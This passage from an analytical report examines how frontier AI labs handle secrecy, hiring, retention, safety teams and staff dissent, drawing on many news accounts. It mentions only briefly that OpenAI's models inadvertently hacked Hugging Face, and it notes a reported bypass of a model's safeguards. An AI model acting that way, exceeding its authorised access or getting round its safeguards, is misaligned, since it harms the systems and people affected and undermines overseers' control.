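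A lab can leave that researcher out without anyone deciding to. Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy suggests how this can happen. She developed it to explain how NASA's managers lost sight of doubts about the shuttle. For example, a few engineers might start a tented project and clear nobody from the safety team, because there is no model to test yet. As the project grows, its leader sends out summaries of the problems the leader thinks are important. The summaries omit a strange training result, so the safety team doesn't know to ask about it. The team gets access to the finished model shortly before release, but the engineers decided long ago that the result was harmless and left it out of the handover.

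"Everything or nothing" clearance makes leaders less likely to consult the safety team, because to get a second opinion on one result they have to give the reviewer access to the whole project. Clearing people for only the parts they need makes consultation easier, but someone still has to guess what the safety team needs to see.

It is unclear whether this has happened at a frontier lab. The people who described tenting to the Financial Times complained that it slowed their work, but no missed danger appears in the accounts of their complaints. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could have reacted sooner when its models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but a slow reaction can have many causes. Such failures are also hard to document, because people who were left out may never learn what they missed.

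One remedy is to let someone look across all the projects. METR's staff at Anthropic partly do this, and Anthropic has also tried using an AI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had Claude Mythos 5 review a risk report and gave it access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. A model can read far more than a human reviewer. But Claude was reviewing a report on the risks of Anthropic's own models, and giving a model such broad access creates another way for secrets to leak.

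### Leak investigations

In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. That June, Aschenbrenner told Patel that he had checked a document about preparing for AGI for sensitive material and then asked three outside researchers to comment on it, which he said was normal at OpenAI at the time. He had also sent board members a memo saying that the company's security was too weak, and he claimed OpenAI told him the memo was a reason for firing him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure.

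Outsiders can't tell which account is right. But if staff commonly shared documents this way, managers could choose whom to punish for it, and an employee with an unwelcome opinion would have reason to be careful. Asking an outside expert about a danger also becomes risky if the company might later call the conversation a leak.

Companies pursue leakers for ordinary business reasons too. In February 2025, Meta fired about 20 employees for leaking, The Verge reported, while it was letting anyone download the weights of its main models.

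### The National Security Agency's request

In late 2026 the US government became involved in deciding who inside the labs could do certain research. On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA, the country's main code-breaking agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research after the labs found weaknesses in widely used encryption. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it.

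Reuters then reported, citing two anonymous sources, that Google had also paused. According to the story, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), the NSA was considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The agency might also demand a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

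Some labs may not have stopped. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that the administration asked for a pause but that it was unclear whether every lab agreed. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had tightened security around their most capable models, but did not mention a pause. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. Altman, however, told a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

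VandeHei reports that the officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the labs' work. This reason for secrecy, like Groves's, is based on national power and could lead to similar rules. The US government often requires clearances for private employees who do secret government work, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

One of Reuters's sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian raised much the same objection as Goldwasser, telling Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

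Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* relays a Financial Times report that about half a dozen Anthropic employees were working inside the NSA, helping it use Mythos. Most of their colleagues presumably can't find out much about what they do there.

### Foreign-born staff

Clearance rules would probably affect foreign researchers most. A Reuters source said the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers at the labs and then forbid them to see it.

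Anthropic's foreign staff had already faced something similar. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order included its own employees. To be sure of complying, the company shut off both models for every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

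The order relied on export law. The law firm Steptoe explains that giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. In the company's view, the bypass had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

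Nearly a week later, many employees still had little idea why the government had acted, NDTV reported. The people who lost access to Mythos included "some of its inventors", according to a New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The government withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker. For 18 days, the order had excluded people by nationality, regardless of what they knew about Mythos, so it may have shut out some of the people best able to find faults in the model.

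There is less evidence about everyday suspicion. City AM links OpenAI's tighter security to growing concern about xenophobia in large technology companies, where many technical staff are of Asian descent, but it names nobody OpenAI treated unfairly. Aschenbrenner told Patel that someone in OpenAI's human resources had called it racist to worry about Chinese espionage. If he remembered correctly, at least one person at the company was already worried about unfair suspicion before the 2024 security changes began.

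## Whom do the labs hire, and what makes people stay?

Most employees now subject to these restrictions joined their lab recently. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Even if nobody had left, more than four in five of its employees on that later date had been there for less than 21 months. When a lab grows this fast, its norms can change even if nobody changes their mind, because the newcomers may not want the same things as the people who hired them.

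### From ten invitations to thousands of jobs

OpenAI's founders recruited their first researchers by personal invitation. In late 2015 Brockman took ten of the people he most wanted to a winery in Napa Valley, and nine joined, Wired reported the following year. One of the nine, Wojciech Zaremba, said other companies had offered him two or three times his market value. The founders could offer him freedom to publish, colleagues he admired and a part in a project they thought historic.

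These recruits gave up money, but they were still well paid. On the day of the launch, Altman emailed Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone large counter-offers, and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He thought the mission was what motivated them, but he wanted to show that OpenAI would look after them. Sutskever earned more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to a tax filing reported by the New York Times. He said he had turned down offers worth several times as much.

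The labs later grew quickly. During 2023, OpenAI went from 375 employees to 770 and Anthropic from 85 to 300, according to Pasricha in The Information's *Pro Weekly* column. OpenAI had about 4,500 staff in March 2026 and aimed for about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tetley (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 |
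| 2024 | Just over 1,000 (May) | About 940 (December) |
| Mid-2025 | Over 3,000 | |
| 2026 | About 4,500 (March) | About 5,300 (September) |

In November 2024 Amodei said that Anthropic had cut back its hiring to maintain quality, because "talent density beats talent mass", according to Contrary Research, which studies private companies for investors. But over the next two years its staff grew more than fivefold. Its revenue grew even faster, from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and serving customers on that scale takes engineers, salespeople and support staff.

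Many of the new jobs have little to do with research. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* lists product development, engineering, research and sales as the main areas of OpenAI's planned hiring. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic was advertising about 90 jobs in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering in August 2026. The sales jobs would exist at any software company, though the people who take them may care about AI risk as much as anyone.

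### A year inside OpenAI

*Reflections on OpenAI* (French-Owen, 2025) is the most detailed account of this growth by an employee. French-Owen joined in May 2024, when OpenAI had a little over 1,000 people, and left about a year later, when it had more than 3,000. By then he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues.

Almost everything about how the company ran was under strain, including reporting lines and hiring. Nearly every leader was doing a very different job from two or three years before, and French-Owen thought this alone explained about 70% of the departures among them. When he arrived, colleagues told him there was no research plan for the next quarter. The company had one by the time he left, much as Weber's account of ageing movements would predict.

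OpenAI had mostly promoted its leaders for having good ideas and carrying them out, but it was starting to hire senior people from outside, which French-Owen welcomed. It had also hired a great many engineers from Meta, who brought Meta's way of working. Much of OpenAI's infrastructure reminded him of Meta's, and someone had rebuilt one of Meta's in-house database systems. DiMaggio and Powell expected rivals to become more alike partly because people carry their habits from one employer to the next. Engineers who bring a database design with them may well also bring ideas about how fast to launch a product.

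French-Owen compared only OpenAI's beginnings to Los Alamos. He thought the company had since become several things, including a consumer business and a supplier to governments. Its people had "very different goals and viewpoints" depending on their team and when they had joined. Those who had been there longest were the most likely to see it as a research lab or a non-profit working for the public good. Many people worked on safety, but more of them dealt with practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons than with the risk of an AI that seeks power.

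He also wrote that "the stakes feel really high" because OpenAI was trying to build AGI, hundreds of millions of people relied on its product for things like medical advice, and the company was competing with some of the largest companies in the world. Employees can feel all three pressures at once, so a serious mood in the office doesn't show that they fear the technology.

French-Owen built a coding product, so he saw less of the research side, and he left on good terms. *Is OpenAI OK?*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes the same years much more harshly. Gwern argues that most of the people whose judgement had guided OpenAI's choice of research had left, that "careerists" had replaced them, and that those who remained no longer felt safe speaking up. He adds that driving out safety researchers would eventually hurt the company's products too, because a safety team had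 helped develop the training method that made chatbots useful. Gwern wrote from outside the company and offers little evidence about the new recruits, while French-Owen worked with them and says everyone he met was trying to do the right thing.

### Hiring for belief

When a job paid much less than the alternatives, taking it was some evidence of commitment. Jobs at Anthropic are now among the best paid in the industry, so accepting one shows very little about a candidate's commitment, and the company has to assess motives in other ways.

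Anthropic does this partly in a culture interview, which every candidate must take. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that an interviewer asked one applicant how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless as a result. Others remember a more general question about safety and revenue, since interviewers work from suggestions rather than a fixed script. Interviewers also ask about a moral quandary the candidate has faced. A person familiar with the matter told Mills that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons.

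Anthropic has held culture interviews from the start, according to its president, Daniela Amodei, but two former employees said the question about the share price was new. Posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, suggest that interviewers were asking it by 2025. The timing is consistent with Anthropic worrying about how its rising value was affecting recruitment.

Huxiu's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, says that the interviewer in Anthropic's culture interview may come from any department and can veto a candidate who has passed every technical test. Moneycontrol's *Anthropic News* (2026), written in Hindi, reports an interview in which Amodei said that Anthropic had turned down many very talented people for reasons other than ability. He credited this selectiveness for the company's success in keeping staff, and said that two people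 who left had come back apologising within two weeks.

It's hard to know how well such a test works. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had admitted they would not be happy if the stock fell to zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Everyone who reads the post learns what not to say, and some candidates already pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. Answers about what a person did in a past dilemma are harder to fake, particularly if the interviewer keeps asking for details, as Huxiu says Anthropic's interviewers do.

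Amodei also uses recruitment to put pressure on other labs. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. In 2024 he said that after this has happened five times, the other company gets sick of it and soon has a team doing the same thing. This gives researchers some power over labs they never join, but only while a rival would rather change its policy than lose the candidate. The evidence that the tactic works comes from Amodei, who benefits from the story.

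Altman made a similar appeal to belief in the summer of 2025, after Meta hired several of OpenAI's researchers. "Missionaries will beat mercenaries," he told staff in a message that Wired published. But he also said OpenAI was reviewing pay for its whole research organisation. In August The Verge reported that about 1,000 OpenAI researchers and engineers were to receive special bonuses, worth millions of dollars for some. Altman evidently didn't think belief alone would keep researchers from taking Meta's offers. The contrast between missionaries and mercenaries also leaves out people like French-Owen, who joined to understand how the models worked, learn from good colleagues and launch a product.

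Choosing people for their beliefs may narrow debate. In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that organisations become more uniform over time because they attract similar people, select the ones who fit and lose the ones who don't. He thought this made organisations pleasant to work in but slow to notice changes around them. At Anthropic, Amodei's writing adds to the effect. He leads through essays, long internal memos and twice-monthly talks that staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests", according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). The Post wrote that this output had established "a constellation of beliefs" at the company.

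The interview may also exclude critics who worry only about the everyday risks of AI products. Huxiu says these candidates rarely pass, because interviewers want to hear about larger dangers. If so, Anthropic may be turning away people who would notice ordinary harm to its users, a problem the labs already study less than universities do.

Defenders of this kind of hiring can reply that commitment makes people more candid. An employee who cares more about the mission than the share price has a stronger reason to object when the company strays from it, and colleagues who trust each other's motives can argue more freely about methods. For the same reason, Hirschman expected loyal members to stay and argue. Huxiu reports that candidates do much better if they challenge Anthropic with good reasons, which suggests that the company doesn't want conformity.

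Open disagreement is common at the labs. Fried and Mills (2026), in *AI's rebellion phase*, describe a small group of elite researchers at OpenAI and other companies who publicly challenge executives and complicate their dealings with Washington. But these researchers are scarce and very well paid, so their candour may come more from bargaining power than from belief. A new salesperson with the same doubts would take a much bigger risk by speaking up.

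Both sides could be right, each about a different kind of disagreement. People who agree that AI could be catastrophic can still disagree sharply about whether a particular model is safe to release. They are less likely to argue about whether Anthropic should build such models at all, because people who think it shouldn't probably don't apply to work there.

### Shares, offers and notice periods

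Labs pay much of their staff's compensation in shares or in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Employees usually earn these gradually, often over four years, which is called vesting. Someone who leaves one year into a four-year grant worth $8 million would typically keep $2 million and lose the rest.

When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at $83 a share, its employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average price of $2.91, plus 1.1 billion shares' worth of other equity, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. Fore puts the average employee's stake at more than $40 million, but early employees raise that average. Cameron cites an estimate that at most 2,800 people hold more than $10 million and about 600 hold more than $100 million.

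Unvested shares give a worried employee a reason to stay, and to keep quiet if they think they could lose their job by objecting. Once the shares have vested and the employee can sell them, the effect may reverse, since people who never need to work again risk less by resigning or annoying their managers. Over the next few years, Anthropic's earliest and most committed staff may therefore also be the freest to leave.

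Competition for staff has loosened some of these ties. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had stopped making new employees wait six months before any of their shares vested. OpenAI told staff that it wanted them to take risks without fear of losing their jobs before they had earned any shares.

Meta relied on very large offers. In June 2025 Altman said on a podcast that it had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, a researcher who then moved from OpenAI to Meta, called the claim that he and two colleagues had received such bonuses "fake news". The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down a Meta offer of about $125 million over four years and accepted when the company doubled it.

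Amodei refused to match individual offers from Meta. He said on a podcast that you shouldn't earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Mark Zuckerberg's dart hit your name. Anthropic sets pay by level and doesn't negotiate. This probably reduces resentment between colleagues, but it's easier for a company to keep to this policy when its shares are rising quickly.

Google DeepMind has used non-compete agreements to hold on to staff. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that these agreements barred some of its employees in Britain from joining a rival for six months or a year after leaving, and that Google kept paying them during that time. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that every week a DeepMind employee contacted him in despair to ask how to escape these terms. Courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are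 based, won't enforce such agreements.

A year is a long time to be away from AI research, so the agreements may keep people at DeepMind who would rather leave. They also delay what competitors learn, as DeepMind's six-month embargo on papers does, so both seem commercial.

### Movement between the labs

Researchers move often despite these incentives to stay. Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in 2026 after a spell at the start-up Thinking Machines, and had joined Meta by August, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026).

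In August 2026, the British firm Zeki Data tried to measure this movement by using public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. It left out managers, interns and sales staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, Meta hired 3 people for each departure, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22.

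These ratios are a weaker measure of loyalty than they seem, because they also depend on how fast a company is growing. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 of them in a year. If the first grows by 20%, it must hire 300 people, a ratio of 3 to 1. If the second grows by 150%, it must hire 1,600, a ratio of 16 to 1, although its people were just as likely to leave.

But growth probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by an average of about 152% a year at Anthropic since 2022 and 97% at OpenAI. If those rates held in 2025, the ratios would imply that departures that year equalled about 7% of Anthropic's starting staff and 21% of OpenAI's. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its recent hires over two years, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. DeepMind almost equalled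 Anthropic without a similar test of belief, though its non-compete agreements may have helped.

Meta's results suggest that money attracts people more reliably than it keeps them. However, its ratio for 2025 may overstate how many people wanted to leave, because Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division that October.

Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Those who left that summer included John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors have now left. Zeki also reports a net loss of expertise in language models, since 19.2% of leavers specialised in them or in related systems but only 15.6% of joiners did. But DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one it lost, so the number of these specialists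 probably still rose, and only their share of the staff would have fallen.

Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, pointed out that DeepMind's staff losses coincided with its tighter rules on publishing. His researchers suggested that the rules may have made the lab less attractive to scientists, as Merton's account of scientific credit would predict. But this is only a correlation, and much else changed at DeepMind in those years. Five current and former employees told Nolan about rivals' cash offers, the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public, low morale, and frustration at Google's place in the AI race. Google also moved people from open-ended science to its Gemini models, and one former engineer said, "Anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab."

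The leavers' destinations are also evidence that the publication rules weren't the main reason they left. At least 39% went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which have published far fewer papers than DeepMind. A researcher whose main complaint was about publishing would more likely have gone to a university. The rules may still have mattered indirectly, because if DeepMind no longer offers more scientific freedom than its rivals, it has to compete on pay.

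### How a lab's opinions can change without anyone changing their mind

An example with invented numbers shows how much recruitment can matter. Suppose a lab has 100 employees, and 40 of them are worried about the dangers of its work. Over a year, 25% of the worried staff leave, but only 10% of the rest do. The lab also grows to 200 people, and 20% of its new hires are worried.

| | Worried | Not worried | Total | Share worried |
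|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |
| After 16 people leave | 30 | 54 | 84 | 36% |
| After the lab hires 116 people | 53 | 147 | 200 | 27% |

The share of staff who are worried falls from 40% to about 27%, mostly because the lab more than doubles its remaining staff by hiring people who are less worried on average. If the same number of people left but worried staff were no more likely to leave than anyone else, the share would still fall to about 28%. If the lab only replaced the 16 people who left, the share would be about 33%, even with worried staff leaving faster.

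The result depends on whom the lab hires. If 40% of the recruits had also been worried, about 38% of the staff would have been worried at the end of the year. A lab that wants to keep its early outlook therefore has good reason to ask about it in interviews.

In the example, the number of worried employees rises from 40 to 53 even though their share falls. Such a lab could have more internal objections and more resignations by alarmed employees than before, while its typical employee became less concerned. An annual staff survey would show only the falling share, and managers might conclude that they had reassured people. They would have to survey the same people each year to find out whether anyone had changed their mind.

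## How do the labs handle disagreement among their own staff?

Staff at the frontier labs argue with their leaders, often in front of colleagues. But it is much rarer for an argument to change what a lab does, because a few executives make most of the important decisions.

### Where people argue

Much of the arguing at Anthropic happens on Slack. Employees keep "notebook" channels where they post their thoughts for colleagues to read, the company's head of growth, Amol Avasare, said on a podcast reported by Digital Today. The Mainstream's *Anthropic promotes open dissent culture, encourages employees to challenge CEO publicly* repeats one of his examples. After an all-hands meeting, an employee objected in Amodei's own channel to how he had put something, and a big debate followed. Amodei also takes questions at his twice-monthly talks, where he speaks for an hour from a three- or four-page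 document, according to Fortune (2026).

These accounts come from Anthropic's executives, and the employee in the example was objecting to a remark, which is easier to take back than a product or a contract. Some people have left despite the open channels. Scripps News reported that Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter. Sharma wrote about repeatedly seeing how hard it was to let values govern actions, at Anthropic and elsewhere, but did not describe anyone suppressing an objection.

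Google DeepMind has a channel for discussing current events, and Alex Turner, a research scientist who worked on AI safety, used it in early 2026 to campaign against a military contract. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) recalls that one of his messages got more than 125 heart reactions. He understood that Google frowned on organising in large channels, so he noted who had reacted and wrote to them privately. He also knew that some senior managers read the channel, and posted arguments there that he felt too junior to send to them directly.

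In October 2024, Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leaders on preparing for AGI, told colleagues in a farewell message that people almost always overestimate how much raising a concern will hurt them. He was senior and had been there for six years, so raising concerns may have hurt him less than it would most staff.

Formal safety reviews also leave the decision to executives. Under OpenAI's December 2023 framework, specialists assess a model's risks and make recommendations, the chief executive or a deputy decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave such decisions to its chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", and staff could report breaches anonymously to the officer. Employees can therefore warn the people who decide, but unlike the most junior sailor on an aircraft carrier, who can stop flights, they have no right to stop a release.

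### OpenAI's teams for long-range questions

OpenAI has repeatedly set up teams to study the long-term consequences of its work and then disbanded them. In July 2023 it announced Superalignment, a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date. This was less generous than it sounded, because the company kept buying more. If its computing power quadrupled, the same amount would be 5% of the total.

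The team apparently never got that much. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

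OpenAI dissolved Superalignment that same week and moved its work into the wider research organisation, Fortune (2024) reported. The company said this would integrate safety more deeply into its research. In his parting message, Leike urged colleagues to "act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing". He evidently thought that taking AGI seriously would make people more careful, and that OpenAI's staff could still make that change.

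Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained by August. He described those who left as "individually giving up". He was estimating from outside, and the total depends on whose work counts as AGI safety, but losing nearly half of a small group within months is a lot even for a company with high turnover.

Brundage's AGI Readiness team ended when he left OpenAI that October. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gives several reasons for leaving and says he can't easily rank them. He wanted time for research, and he wanted both to be less biased and to look less biased. He had already told executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. He also found the limits on publishing too tight, although he had helped write several versions of them and thought some limits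 were reasonable.

Brundage also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. They may therefore have agreed with him about the size of the problem even as the company broke up the team that worked on it. OpenAI supported his decision to work independently. It moved the team's economists under its new chief economist and spread its other members among existing teams. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on policy with him, left soon afterwards, writing that she couldn't see a place at OpenAI to continue that kind of work.

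Some of Brundage's projects went to Mission Alignment, a new team under Joshua Achiam that was meant to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. The team lasted less than a year and a half. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven members to other jobs and named Achiam "chief futurist". OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation, according to Ropek's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026). Data Phoenix reported that OpenAI also described the team as a support function that explained the mission to employees and the public, which would mean it had little power to begin with.

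A larger change followed in July 2026, when OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a research leader who became vice-president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. The two accounts, both covered in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), agree that biological and cyber risks have separate leaders. OpenAI says these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, while the Financial Times says no single team does the work any more.

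There is a good argument for spreading safety staff across engineering teams. People who work beside engineers see problems earlier, and a central team can end up writing reports that the engineers ignore. But safety staff who are spread out may answer to managers with a product to launch, and each has to object alone. If they have their own team, its leader can complain on everyone's behalf when the company breaks a promise, as Leike did about computing power.

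OpenAI's later conduct doesn't settle the matter. In early August 2026 it slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber abilities had reached what it called a critical threshold. Someone at OpenAI could still make that decision after the reported break-up, though the company has not said who. Fast-growing companies also reorganise often, and OpenAI's product teams were under strain too.

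### Research that embarrasses the company

Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru, a leader of its Ethical AI team, began in late 2020 over a paper. She and her co-authors argued that large language models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudice from text on the internet, and write so fluently that readers credit them with understanding. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or take Google employees' names off it. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would plan to leave if Google didn't tell her. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says the company fired her.

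Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper left out relevant work and had gone to review one day before the deadline instead of two weeks. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for how the episode had affected staff, but Gebru did not return. In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company.

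When this happened, Google was already using language models in its search engine and had an ordinary commercial interest in how people saw them. The race over chatbots came two years later, so it can't explain what happened. Fear of AGI doesn't explain it either, because the paper was about harms that existing models could already cause.

OpenAI's economists described a similar pressure in 2025. Tom Cunningham left that September and wrote in a farewell message that his team was caught between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Landymore's *Closed Book* cites a Wired report in which four people said OpenAI had become more guarded about research suggesting AI could hurt the economy, and that at least two economic researchers had quit over it.

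Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered on Slack that the company should talk about "hard subjects". But he thought people expect OpenAI to take responsibility for the technology's results, not only publish on them, because it also puts the technology into the world. Taking responsibility is a reasonable ambition, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI would need to publish less while it looks for solutions. Outsiders also can't judge how much OpenAI held back without seeing the unpublished work.

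Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in the New York Times that OpenAI had stopped asking some of the questions she had joined to study. Users had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and she argued that selling advertising based on such confidences would give a company an incentive to influence people in ways nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. She thought OpenAI might already be eroding its principles to keep people using the product. OpenAI had said that advertisements would not affect ChatGPT's answers, but that promise does not fully address her argument, which was mostly a prediction about how the incentives would change the company's behavior later.

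Brundage, Cunningham and Hitzig all worked on how AI affects society, where a finding can embarrass the company without revealing anything useful to a competitor. Fear of helping rivals or criminals is therefore a weak explanation for OpenAI's limits on this kind of research, and concern for the company's reputation is a better one. Before the board briefly removed Altman in 2023, he had also criticised one of its members, Helen Toner, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company, according to Fortune (2024).

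### Google and the military, from 2018 to 2026

Military contracts make it easier to measure staff influence, because employees ask for something specific and the company either does it or doesn't. Google's staff won the first big dispute. In 2018 they learned that the company was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage under Project Maven. The engineer Liz Fong-Jones drew attention to it in an internal blog post, according to an account republished by the AI Now Institute. Thousands signed a petition asking Google to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for war, and several employees resigned.

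Google's leaders resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract. They also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. This was less than the petition had asked for, since Google could still work with the military in other ways.

Google then made such a campaign harder to repeat. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, says in an interview that the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* describes a May 2024 letter in which 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, urged it to drop military contracts. In August 2024, signers told Time that they had received no meaningful answer. Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance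 from its principles in February 2025.

The next dispute began in February 2026, when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Turner feared that this would permit autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and tried to stop Google from agreeing. He thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary engineers quit, but might care a great deal if a few people it could not replace did. Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Within a day or two, Turner collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to oppose any deal that allowed either use.

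In March, Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Turner then took leave to write a 25-page proposal, which military-law experts helped him improve. It called for human control over each use of force and a ban on using AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people nobody was investigating. A seven-person review body would advise on contracts. Executives could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all AI employees would disclose that they had, in an attempt to give staff some influence without a veto.

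Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to their own staff, who seemed enthusiastic but told him an answer would take months. Meanwhile, senior managers had been assuring him that Google would never accept such terms. In late April he learned from a group on the private messaging app Signal that Google had signed. The contract states that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. But it gives Google no veto over lawful uses and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

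More than 580 employees had signed a final letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. One DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues didn't know about the deal because Google had never clearly announced it to staff. Turner resigned in June. He warns that readers can't verify his descriptions of private conversations, and he doesn't know why the policy staff never finished their evaluation. Still, the contract's published wording supports his main complaint.

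His campaign had some effect outside the company. According to a New York Times report he quotes, some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google in March, partly because it had abandoned Maven and partly because its researchers had signed the brief for Anthropic. Google also dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, although its entry had been among the successful ones. Staff objections may have contributed to that decision, but the evidence is weak.

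### Anthropic and OpenAI against the same demand

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms because they would have removed its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using its products, and Anthropic went to court. More than 60 people at OpenAI and 300 at Google signed an open letter asking their own companies to take Anthropic's side. The dispute shows little about how much influence Anthropic's own staff have, because its leaders had already taken the position that the signers were demanding.

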